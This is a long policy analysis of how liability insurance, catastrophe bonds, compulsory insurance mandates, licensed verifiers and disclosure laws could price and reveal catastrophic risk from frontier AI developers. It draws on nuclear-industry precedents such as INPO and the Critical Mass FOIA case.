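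The developers' reactions could be more informative than the formula. Friedman expects them to monitor one another, agree on safety practices and perhaps form a mutual, as many large American law firms have done. A mutual could offer each member cover according to the precautions it takes, so its prices would reflect the opinions of rivals, who understand the technology far better than most insurers. But rivals might overcharge a competitor to hurt it, or keep everyone's price low to avoid frightening the public. Friedman also points out that developers would have little to fear if courts rarely found them liable.

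### A government backstop that charges by risk

An ordinary government backstop would not produce a price for catastrophic risk. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism. Trout and colleagues describe that program as a straight subsidy and say there is evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for AI in stages, with layers similar to those for nuclear power. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks what would justify spending public money on the risks of a private technology that, unlike vaccines, may not clearly provide a public good.

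Trout's 2024 paper proposes a public insurance program that anyone training a model above a certain size would have to join, paying a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and a yearly survey would ask experts, including the developers, how likely those disasters were. For a 0.1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be about $1 billion.

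Developers would have an obvious reason to give low estimates. Trout proposes using the Bayesian Truth Serum to address this. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer, and experts earn a bonus if their answer is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30 percent of experts say the chance of a certain disaster is above 1 percent, while the typical prediction was that 20 percent would say so. Each expert in that 30 percent scores the natural logarithm of 0.3 ÷ 0.2, or about 0.41. Those who said the chance was below 1 percent score the natural logarithm of 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or about -0.13.

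The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than others predict, and so expects to score best by answering honestly. This works only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest too. Trout would therefore make sure independent experts far outnumbered developers, fine anyone who colluded, and perhaps ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee.

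If the government published the survey results, outsiders would get a direct estimate of the losses that no insurer covers. Developers could also reveal how worried they were without disclosing sensitive details of their models. But Trout's sample question is about a model of a given size, so the survey would need questions about each developer by name to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

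Experts are scored only against each other's answers, so they would not lose money if they all made the same mistake. The survey is closer to an opinion poll with good incentives than to an insurance price. Its main advantage is that all payments happen in advance. Trout notes that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either, but a developer that has already paid its fee cannot avoid it by going bankrupt.

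### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers sell catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an AI Frontiers article, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that AI developers do the same. Investors would pay money into a separate legal entity, which would keep it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly coupon. If a defined disaster happened, the entity would use some or all of the money to pay for the damage. If not, investors would get it back when the bond ended.

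Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money in advance, so they can't escape their losses by going bankrupt. A developer could also sell a $100 million bond that paid out only if damage passed $100 billion. Its price would reflect the chance of such a disaster, but not its size. The price of an ordinary $100 million policy can't reflect that chance, because much smaller losses would also use up the policy.

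Investors want more than their expected loss in return. Reti and Weil calculate the coupon like this:

coupon = expected loss + (expected loss × risk multiple)

A bond's coupon is the expected loss, meaning the average share of their money that investors lose each year, plus a multiple of that loss. The multiple has been roughly 2 to 5 for past bonds, and higher for poorly understood risks. For AI, Reti and Weil guess at an expected loss of 2 percent a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. An outsider who saw a 12 percent coupon would infer an expected loss of 4 percent if the multiple were 2, but 1.7 percent if it were 6.

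The multiple would probably be hard to estimate for AI. Hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, which is one reason investors like catastrophe bonds. An AI disaster would probably drag down technology shares, so investors would demand more for the same chance of loss. Bond buyers also tend to rely on outside modelers. *Modelling and valuation of catastrophe bonds across multiple regions* (2025) notes that a specialized firm typically estimates the risk before a bond goes on sale. If every investor starts from one firm's estimate, the coupon mostly reflects that estimate.

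A catastrophe bond's terms must also define what triggers a payment. The risk that the payment won't match the actual losses is called basis risk. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026), a study of bonds for German windstorms, treats the choice of trigger as a trade-off between basis risk and moral hazard. A trigger based on the sponsor's own losses matches them closely but gives the sponsor less reason to limit them. A trigger based on measured wind speeds avoids that problem but can miss real damage.

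A catastrophe bond for hurricanes can pay out when wind speed passes a set level, but AI has no equivalent measure. Reti and Weil suggest using a measurable event, such as a system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, but it is hard to say which events would reliably indicate a catastrophe. A trigger based on court awards would be accurate but slow, and a big lawsuit may outlast the bond, which usually runs for about three years. A trigger based on AI losses across the whole industry would avoid arguments about who was to blame, but the bond's price would not reflect any one developer's risk. Reti and Weil also suggest holding the money after a technical failure until a court confirms liability.

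Reti and Weil would adjust each developer's coupon using an independent index of its safety practices. Because the adjustment would reflect the index, outsiders would learn investors' own views only from the bond's later trading price.

They also argue that if bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers and regulators had assumed. But investors could just as easily refuse because the trigger was vague or because nobody had a good model. Trout and colleagues add that developers know far more than investors do, and that someone would still have to do a costly assessment before selling a bond. Such bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. Reti and Weil estimate that five developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds at first, which is no more cover than a few insurers might already sell. Developers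 would have little reason to pay even that to cover very large disasters unless a regulator required it.

### Letting insurers bet against each other

*Secondary Risk Markets* starts from the fact that a customer buys from whichever insurer thinks the risk is lowest. In its example, Alice wants to borrow a camera worth $1,000. Bob thinks there is a 5 percent chance that she will break it and insures her for $51. Carol thinks the chance is 9 percent, but she can't make money from Bob's mistake, so the price stays at $51.

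Under one proposal, Bob would have to offer bets on the camera as well as insurance, with $10 of bets at each percentage point from 0 to 100. Carol would buy the four between 5 and 9 percent for $2.80 and collect $40 if the camera broke. With more trading, the price might settle around 7 percent, and Alice would pay about $70 for insurance. In the AI market, an insurer that thinks a developer is too dangerous can only decline to insure it, and outsiders can't tell how worried the insurer was. If the insurer could bet instead, its opinion would change a public price.

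The price of a bet on a very rare event could stay too high because betting against it earns so little. Suppose a contract that pays $1,000 after a catastrophe sells for $1, which implies a 0.1 percent chance. Someone who thinks the true chance is half that would have to set aside $999 for a year to earn 50 cents on average, and few people would bother. A commenter on the post also points out that Carol now gains if the camera breaks. Similarly, someone with a large bet on an AI-assisted cyberattack would have a reason to help it happen.

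Nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die, so the market can't price that risk. The author concludes that people would have to use ordinary insurance and bet on short-term questions that will have an answer, such as the outcomes of copyright lawsuits against AI companies. But losses from those lawsuits are among the insured losses least likely to have the same causes as a catastrophe.

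## Whether compulsory insurance would make developers disclose

Developers can now choose whether to apply for insurance, how much to ask for and which insurers to approach. One that doesn't want outsiders to read its safety tests can go without. A law could end that choice by making developers carry liability insurance before they train or release their most capable models. Supporters of such a mandate mainly want to prevent harm and make sure there is money for victims. It might also bring out information that developers now keep to themselves, and the argument that it would has five steps:

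1. The law makes every frontier developer apply for cover.
2. Insurers ask for evidence from inside the company.
3. Developers answer truthfully, because a false answer can cost them the policy.
4. Insurers check the answers.
5. What insurers learn changes the price or the terms.

The argument needs all five steps to hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all five holding would be only about a third. In practice the steps are partly correlated, because the wording of the law affects most of them.

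### Every developer has to apply

Developers have little financial reason to buy the available cover, and overconfidence makes them less likely to buy it. In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout suggests that the most successful developers are probably the ones that most underestimate the danger, and such a company would see the least need for cover. A mandate would make every developer apply. It would also end adverse selection, since the safer companies could not drop their cover when the price rose.

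The easiest way around a mandate is a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. Large corporations commonly have one, often to meet a legal requirement such as workers' compensation. According to Trout, captives save their parent companies money, let them deal directly with reinsurers, and reduce how much information they have to share. He expects the largest AI companies, such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft, to use captives to meet a permissive mandate. If a developer paid its own captive $24 million a year for $300 million of cover, the money would stay within the corporate group and nobody outside it would need to read the safety tests.

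Trout would bar "pure" captives, which insure only their parent. He argues that this would also protect competition, because smaller developers can't insure themselves. A milder rule could allow captives that pass most of the risk to independent reinsurers, who would want to see the evidence first. Lawmakers would also have to refuse to accept proof of sufficient funds in place of a policy. Anthropic has enough cash to pass almost any such test without answering questions about its models.

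Any mandate also has to define who must buy insurance. A developer just below the threshold, or one that releases its models from another country, might never have to apply.

### Insurers ask for evidence from inside the company

According to *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, Help Net Security's interview with David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, some underwriters already ask AI companies for records of bias tests, rules for human oversight, evaluation results and model cards, which are short documents about what a model is for and how it performs. An insurer that had to pay for a catastrophe would want much more, such as reports of failed safety tests, logs of incidents during training and details of how the company guards its models against theft.

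Insurers may not know which documents to ask for, but Weil expects prices to lead developers to disclose them. For frontier AI, he calls the extra amount that insurers charge for uncertainty "a tax on opacity and misalignment".

In theory this pressure could be very strong. If three developers have expected losses of $10 million, $20 million and $60 million a year, an insurer that can't tell them apart charges each of them $30 million plus loadings. The safest developer can save $20 million by proving how safe it is, so it opens its records. The insurer now knows that the other two average $40 million and raises their premiums, which gives the middle developer a reason to open its records too. The insurer can then work out the last developer's risk even if it stays silent. Economists call this unraveling. Without a mandate, the riskiest developer could drop its insurance and keep its risk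 hidden.

Unraveling works only if the insurer knows that the evidence exists. A developer that has never tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon has no result to disclose. If insurers charge it an average price, it pays less than a rival that ran the test and disclosed an alarming result, so a mandate could discourage testing. Insurers could prevent this by naming the tests they require, or by charging a developer that skips them as much as one whose model failed.

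### Developers answer truthfully

Anyone who applies for insurance has a legal duty to be honest about the risk, but how much they must volunteer depends on where they are. English law was long among the strictest. The Marine Insurance Act 1906, whose principle courts applied to other insurance as well, required applicants to reveal every material fact they knew, even if the insurer hadn't asked. A fact is material if it would influence a careful insurer's decision to accept the risk or set the price. If the applicant left one out, the insurer could rescind the policy, treating it as if it had never existed. The Insurance Act 2015 softened this for businesses. An insurer can still rescind if the customer misled it deliberately or recklessly, but after an innocent mistake it may only be able to reduce the claim payment in proportion to how much it undercharged.

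In most American states, an insurance applicant must answer the insurer's questions truthfully but generally doesn't have to volunteer other information, as long as it doesn't hide a fact in bad faith. California's Insurance Code goes further and requires each side to disclose the material facts that it knows and the other cannot find out. An insurer can rescind the policy even if the concealment was unintentional. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, though their policies may name another state's law.

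Statements in an application can also become warranties if the policy incorporates the application and makes cover depend on them. An ordinary answer is a representation, which the insurer relies on when it agrees to the policy, and it usually matters only if it was false and material when given. A warranty is a promise in the contract that something is true or will stay true. Traditionally, any breach of a warranty released the insurer, even if it had nothing to do with the loss, though English law and many US states have relaxed this rule.

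For example, a developer might write that it keeps its models only on computers with no link to the internet. If this statement is a representation, it must be true on the day the policy starts. If it is a continuing warranty, and an engineer copies a model to a connected laptop five months later, the insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim.

Insurers act on false answers. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had said it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers alleged that it did so only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to rescind the policy.

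Customers with good lawyers bargain to weaken this threat. Halbreich advises them to insist that a false answer counts only if it was material and knowingly false, affects cover only for the people responsible, and never justifies rescinding the whole policy. He adds that a risk manager can vouch for a company's written rules more easily than for whether people follow them. A frontier developer that won these terms could hand over its safety policy and promise very little about whether its staff follow it. The employee who fills in the application often doesn't know what every product team is running, so even an honest answer may be wrong.

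Even without such terms, the fear of losing cover may not be enough to make developers disclose. An insurer that aims for a loss ratio of 50 percent and estimates a 3 percent yearly chance of a full-limit loss would charge $120 million a year for a $2 billion policy. If the developer has a test result that would raise the estimate to 5 percent and the premium to $200 million, hiding it saves $80 million a year. If the true chance is 5 percent and the insurer would manage to rescind the policy after half of all losses, hiding the result costs the developer an average of $50 million a year in lost cover. Disclosure would be cheaper only if the insurer succeeded in rescinding more than 80 percent of the time.

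Compulsory insurance can also make rescission harder. Lawmakers require cover partly so that victims get paid, and rescinding a policy would leave victims with only the developer's own money. Under motor insurance laws in Britain and some American states, an insurer must generally pay an injured third party even if the driver lied to get the policy, and can then try to recover the money from the driver. If AI law copied this rule, a developer that lied would risk a later lawsuit from its insurer, but that would be a weak deterrent if the disaster would bankrupt the developer anyway.

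A mandate would therefore need its own penalties for companies that give false answers and for the executives who sign them. Developers could also lose permission to operate, as a reactor owner can if it lacks sufficient financial protection.

### Insurers check the answers

Insurers check little when a policy is small, as cyber insurance shows, and a mandate would not change this by itself. If a permanent team of inspectors at one developer cost $3 million a year, it would use up more than a third of the $8 million premium on a $100 million policy priced at 8 percent of the limit. If the team found that the yearly chance of a full-limit loss was 6 percent rather than 4, the insurer would avoid underestimating its expected claims by $2 million a year, which is less than the team's cost. On a $2 billion policy, the same finding would be worth $40 million a year.

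But no insurer is likely to write a $2 billion policy alone. If 20 insurers took $100 million each, each would have the same weak reason to pay for inspectors and would hope another insurer did it. Nuclear insurers avoid this by sharing one engineering staff. AI insurers could appoint a lead underwriter to inspect for all of them.

Competition makes checking harder still, since a developer can choose the insurer that asks the fewest questions. Trout adds that after an insurer helps its customers become safer, a competitor may win them away with a lower price. He cites studies in which monopoly insurers spent more on preventing losses. A mandate does at least prevent customers from dropping their cover when their risk falls.

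### The answers change the price or the terms

Insurers won't keep paying for inspections if they don't use the results. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could use what they learn to vary premiums fairly. Trout replies that insurers can require particular safeguards as a condition of cover, such as protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. A developer then has a reason to show that it has the safeguard, regardless of the effect on its premium.

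What insurers ask also depends on what courts would make a developer pay for. In practice, negligence often means falling short of what the industry normally does, so under that rule an insurer wants to know whether its customer does what its rivals do. Trout argues that the insurer would then want every customer to meet the industry's usual standard but would have little interest in raising it, and that a monopoly might try to keep it low. Under strict liability, any fact that changed the chance of harm would matter to the insurer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill for strict liability, arguing that victims cannot prove negligence when the relevant choices about design, training and safety stay inside a few companies.

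In their comments to a panel advising California on AI, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that compulsory insurance would stop tracking risk if the law did not hold companies liable. This could happen under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). As introduced in February, the bill would exempt a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill, which PPC Land reports OpenAI backed, concerns events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. An insurer of such a developer would want to know whether it had published the documents and avoided recklessness, but would have little reason to ask how well its safeguards worked.

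### Trout's two mandates

To show how much the design matters, Trout compares a mandate he thinks would achieve little with one he favors.

| Feature | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Harms | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes only |
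| Exclusions | Allowed | None for harms such as weapons of mass destruction, failures of critical infrastructure and widespread harm from AI agents |
| Captives | Allowed | Barred |
| Insurer's financial strength | Any insurer qualifies | High rating required, such as A from the agency AM Best |
| Likely sellers | Several competing surplus lines insurers | A mutual or a compulsory pool |

The broad mandate would be easy to satisfy. Trout expects large surplus lines insurers to compete for the business and wait to see what losses occur instead of studying each customer. They would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if the law let them. If it didn't, catastrophic risk would be a small part of a small policy. An industry insider told Trout that insurers might then form a working group at best, and at worst give the job to someone who is already busy. Thousands of businesses would fill in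 applications, but the questions would mostly concern routine errors.

Under the narrow mandate, an insurer would have the best reason to ask hard questions, because it would have few customers, a lot of money at stake and no way to exclude the worst outcomes from coverage. But based on his conversations in the industry, Trout expects the ordinary market to fail if the required limit is much more than $500 million. If nobody sold the insurance, a strict mandate would amount to a ban, and Trout doesn't want AI development to stop only because insurance is unavailable.

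Weil is less troubled by a developer that can't afford the premium and has to slow down or change direction, and says the system would then be working. That may be right when the price reflects the danger of the developer's own practices. But if nobody offers cover at any price, the reason might be that insurers lack capital or data, and they would then turn away a careful developer too. Congress avoided this problem with reactors by requiring owners to carry only as much private cover as they could buy on reasonable terms, but a similar rule for AI would leave developers with the small policies they can buy now.

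Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual and threatening them with a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers share a risk that the ordinary market won't accept. The pool would charge more than a mutual and probably do less to prevent losses. He compares it to the nuclear pool, although insurers formed that one voluntarily.

A mutual would avoid the shortage of sellers and could borrow engineers from its members, who have most of the expertise. If five members each paid $160 million a year, or 8 percent of a $2 billion limit, their premiums would total $800 million, and the mutual would need two and a half years without claims or expenses to collect enough for one full loss. The members would therefore have to put up capital at the start or promise to pay more after a disaster.

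Like a captive, a mutual is owned by the companies whose risks it judges. A captive's parent bears all of its own losses, but in a mutual of five equal members, the other four would bear 80 percent of any member's losses, so they would have good reason to find out what that member was doing. Nuclear utilities lost little by letting each other's engineers in because they mostly had regional monopolies. But AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they might refuse to show a rival's engineer the evidence the mutual needed.

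The $2 billion limit is about 1.5 percent of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic reported in September 2026. For a developer that rich, the policy would add very little to what victims could recover, and would be useful mainly for its inspections. Schemes meant only to pay victims don't need inspections. Trout gives the example of the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so its administrators don't need to work out which companies are careless.

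### Insurers or licensed verifiers

Lawmakers could also have outsiders other than insurers check developers. In the leading proposals, the state licenses private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to check developers against safety goals. The developer typically chooses and pays the organization that checks it. Weil compares this conflict of interest to that of the credit rating agencies before 2008, when issuers of mortgage securities could shop for a favorable rating.

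Supporters of verification cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products and whose tests manufacturers now pay for. Weil answers that the laboratory earned its authority while it worked for fire insurers. He argues that having manufacturers pay still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so manufacturers need a test that buyers trust. A frontier developer's customers have less reason to care whether its model attacks someone else's network.

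Weil prefers the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by car insurers and rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Car insurers have to pay when a customer injures someone, so they want accurate ratings. They can also check the ratings against millions of claims, while insurers of frontier developers would have almost none. Competing insurers fund the institute together, so the example supports Trout's case for pooling at least as well as Weil's case for competition.

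Under Weil's plan, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and make sure insurers could pay claims, but it would not evaluate AI models itself. Insurers would evaluate developers or hire specialists to do it. Each policy would cover a developer's whole operation for a year, but the insurer could reassess it sooner after events such as a new frontier training run, a decision to publicly release a model's weights, or a capability beyond those already evaluated. A developer might therefore have to disclose more than once a year. For the extreme losses that premiums hardly reflect, Weil would also make insurers reveal their assessments and hold them responsible for false ones.

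Defenders of verification organizations think the state can keep these organizations honest. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the idea, wants them to compete, improve their methods over time, and lose their licenses if their work proves inadequate. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the flexibility of a system that does not write detailed technical standards into law. Weil objects that a government able to check the verifiers' work would have little need for them.

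A regulator can reduce the conflict of interest without judging technical work, which weakens that objection. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues found that pollution auditors reported more truthfully when factories no longer chose or paid them and someone rechecked a sample of their readings. An opinion about an AI model is harder to recheck than a smokestack reading, but the regulator could at least assign the verifiers and pay them from a common fund.

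A law can give a verifier access to a developer's records, while an insurer has to bargain for it. But a verifier that is wrong may lose only its license and reputation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US House of Representatives, would make licensed verifiers immune from most lawsuits over harms they had assessed, with an exception for death or serious injury that results from willful misconduct, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act generally requires the private bodies that certify high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance for their own work.

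CSIS suggests combining the two by licensing verification organizations whose audits insurers could use. If the insurer chose the verifier, the developer would have to open its records, and the insurer would lose money if the verifier missed something.

### Requiring reports directly

Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer that lawmakers require disclosure directly rather than through insurers. They approve of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. The law caps penalties at $1 million, even when an incident causes over $1 billion in damage or kills more than 50 people. The governor signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a broader bill that relied more on liability.

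Schwarcz and Wolff base their case on the history of cyber insurance. For two decades, they argue, regulators assumed that insurers would gather data on cyberattacks, but insurers tried and failed. In 2022 Congress finally passed a law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report such incidents. If companies had started reporting 20 years ago, insurers would now know much more about which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that regulators would struggle as much as insurers to decide which AI safeguards to require, but think reports would help both.

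A reporting law is a more direct way to get developers to disclose than an insurance mandate. It applies even to a company that owns a captive insurer, and it works even if no insurer offers cover. But the developer writes the report, and nobody who reads it loses money if it is too optimistic. A $1 million penalty also means almost nothing to a company worth a trillion dollars, whereas the company could lose 2,000 times as much if an insurer rescinded a $2 billion policy. And a law can only require reports on subjects that lawmakers thought of, while an underwriter can ask further questions about a strange answer.

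Weil and Arnold think reports are useful mainly because they let others act. They point out that decades of good public evidence about climate change did little, on its own, to change how fossil fuel companies behaved. They think better information makes liability and private contracts work better but cannot replace them. A developer that had to file a public risk report would also find it harder to give its insurer a different account, so a reporting law might make an insurance mandate more effective.

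### Laws and bills by late 2026

Legislatures have mostly chosen reports and verification, and compulsory insurance for frontier developers still seems to be only a proposal in the United States. Weil wrote in July 2026 that connecting insurance to the FRONTIER Act would take an amendment. None of the state laws on AI developers that the law firm Steptoe (2026) had recorded as enacted by August 3 mentions insurance in its title.

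| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Large developers report risks and safeguards |
| Connecticut's AI law | Enacted spring 2026 | Starts a pilot with up to five approved verification organizations |
| Virginia HB 797 and SB 384 | Enacted by August 2026 | Directs a state commission to study verification organizations |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 9, 2026 | Sets up a voluntary system of verification organizations |
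| Illinois SB 3444 | Introduced February 2026, not on Steptoe's list of enacted laws | Would protect developers from some lawsuits if they publish safety documents |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Would require reports from developers and regular outside assessment of the largest |

SB 813 became law, although Weil wrote in late July 2026 that it had failed. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), which reproduces the official history, shows that the bill was then waiting in an Assembly committee. A Senate committee had held it back in May 2025 and revived it in January 2026. The Assembly passed it 67 to 6 on August 30, and the governor approved it on September 9 as Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes.

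Weil was right to worry about the early version of the bill, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes along with the later ones. Under that version, courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a private body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. An insurer might then have cared more about the certificate than about the model. The official summary of the signed version no longer mentions this presumption. The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to act on choosing and regulating the verification organizations, which must report every year to the agency and the legislature.

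*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes California's system as voluntary and says the law takes effect on January 1. A developer with something to hide can therefore decline to take part. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Weil reports that in Connecticut, a certificate from an approved organization will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. This gives companies some reason to volunteer.

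The FRONTIER Act would require developers to disclose more than any of these laws. According to a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two lead sponsors, all frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they used only internally. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

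PolicyRisk says that developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to be assessed by a licensed verifier at least every six months and give the verifier unredacted records. They would have 14 days to respond to the findings. These rules could miss a well-funded newcomer, which could train a very capable model long before it earned $5 billion.

OpenAI has endorsed compulsory outside reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The House sent HB9925 to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that its other lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November, and that a combined AI package might reach a full House vote in December.

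The bill could also limit states' power to require insurance. PolicyRisk says it would stop them from adding catastrophic-risk obligations for developers on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state could argue that insurance is a separate subject, but a developer could reply that requiring an insurer to inspect it before it can operate amounts to requiring an outside audit.

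## Whether what insurers learn reaches the public

If compulsory insurance made a developer open its records to its insurer, the public would still not learn what was in them. Insurers pass some of what they learn to government agencies, which may publish it or keep it confidential.

### What insurance regulators publish

Many states let anyone search online for the standard policy wording and price tables that licensed insurers file with them. These filings show what an insurer offers to a type of customer, but they don't name customers or show what any of them paid.

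State rules commonly let an underwriter raise or lower the filed price, often by up to 25 percent, for things the table leaves out, such as the quality of a company's management. If the table gives a price of $100,000, one company may pay $75,000 and another $125,000. The adjustment reflects the insurer's opinion of how careful each company is. Outsiders most want to know that opinion, but it stays in the insurer's files.

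Many states also exempt policies for large companies from some filing rules, on the theory that such customers can look after themselves. Surplus lines insurers are largely free of these rules, but California's Insurance Code requires the broker who places a surplus lines policy to report the customer's name, the insurers and the premium to the state, which must keep the report confidential. The state may therefore already have records of the premiums OpenAI and Anthropic pay, which outsiders can only guess at.

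| Document | Does the state get it? | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording and price tables of licensed insurers | Yes | Usually |
| Terms negotiated for a large company | Often not | No |
| Surplus lines policy | Basic details, from the broker | No, apart from market totals |
| Application for insurance | Only if it examines the insurer | No, unless it becomes evidence in court |
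| Inspection report | Only if it examines the insurer | No, unless it becomes evidence in court |

People who sue a company can learn more about its insurance, because federal court rules require a defendant, early in the case, to show the plaintiff any policy that might pay the damages. Writers and others who have sued AI developers may therefore know coverage limits that newspapers have had to estimate. But the parties don't normally file these policies with the court, so the public does not see them.

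### Confidential reports on nuclear plants

For decades, some insurers and officials have been able to read nuclear industry safety reports that the public cannot. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) took on that job. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months against standards higher than the legal minimum set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO also wrote event reports, which described a mishap at one plant so that others could avoid it.

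GAO found that INPO gave its plant evaluations to the owners' mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), but not to the insurers that sold liability cover, including American Nuclear Insurers. (GAO's answer also lists NEIL among the insurers that did not receive them, apparently by mistake.) According to Trout, NEIL's prices depend partly on INPO's inspections. NEIL insured the owners' own losses, such as damage to the plant, while the insurer that would have to compensate the public had to rely on its own inspections.

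INPO's vice president later gave a different account, writing to the NRC that INPO provided each evaluation only to the utility that ran the plant (Kindley 1994). The practice may have changed after 1991, or NEIL may have received a grade instead of the full report. In either case, outsiders saw neither the evaluation nor its effect on the premium. They can't compare NEIL's prices with a competitor's either, because NEIL insures essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to the rating agency AM Best (2025). In 2004, NEIL sent the NRC a summary of its pricing model for one type of policy, and the NRC agreed to withhold it from the public.

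NRC inspectors could read INPO's evaluations but not keep them. The agency tightened its rules in August 1990, after a House subcommittee complained that it had licensed the Seabrook plant without reviewing some INPO reports. Under those rules, inspectors had to read every evaluation but could not copy one for colleagues or base regulatory action on it. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records that a federal agency holds, so the public could not use it to get evaluations that inspectors had read and returned.

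### The *Critical Mass* case

The NRC held copies of INPO's event reports, and in 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an antinuclear group founded by Ralph Nader, asked for them. The NRC refused, citing Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects confidential commercial information. Under a 1974 court ruling, information counted as confidential if publishing it would probably make it harder for the government to get necessary information or substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it.

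The NRC argued that if the public could read the reports, INPO would stop sending them and they would become less candid. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1987), a panel of three federal appeals judges was not convinced. INPO had not suggested that it would stop writing the reports or sending them to its members, and the NRC admitted that it could force INPO or the utilities to hand them over. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that it was plausible that INPO would analyze accidents less frankly, but that the record was "barren" of support for this claim.

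The case went back to the trial judge, who again ruled for the NRC. In 1991 another panel asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO. Their testimony would have tested the argument directly, but the full court set the panel's decision aside and reheard the case itself.

The D.C. Circuit ruled seven to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) that information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The court kept the 1974 test only for information that companies must provide. The majority called it "a matter of common sense" that publication would discourage companies from cooperating, so agencies no longer had to prove it in each case. Ginsburg dissented, objecting that a company could now make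 a whole category of information confidential by withholding it for long enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, according to the Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Lets Critical Mass Stand* (1993).

Critical Mass also alleged that the NRC had planned much broader mandatory reporting but dropped the plan when INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The majority replied that the Act doesn't require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

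GAO found a small example of private warnings replacing public ones. The NRC published about 90 notices a year about possible safety problems. In about 12 cases over two years, it decided not to publish one because INPO had already warned the industry. One case involved relief valves that plants had set incorrectly. The public could still read the utilities' own reports of each incident, but not the NRC's judgment that other plants might have the same problem. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of whether INPO had warned the industry. If lawmakers dropped public reporting by AI developers because insurers were collecting safety information, they would risk a similar loss.

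### Whether candor depends on secrecy

INPO's officials told GAO that publication would make utilities defensive and their staff less open. They also expected utilities to aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence, because critics could not fault them for meeting it. This is plausible because an evaluation against very high standards lists many shortcomings that break no rule, and newspapers might report all of them as dangers.

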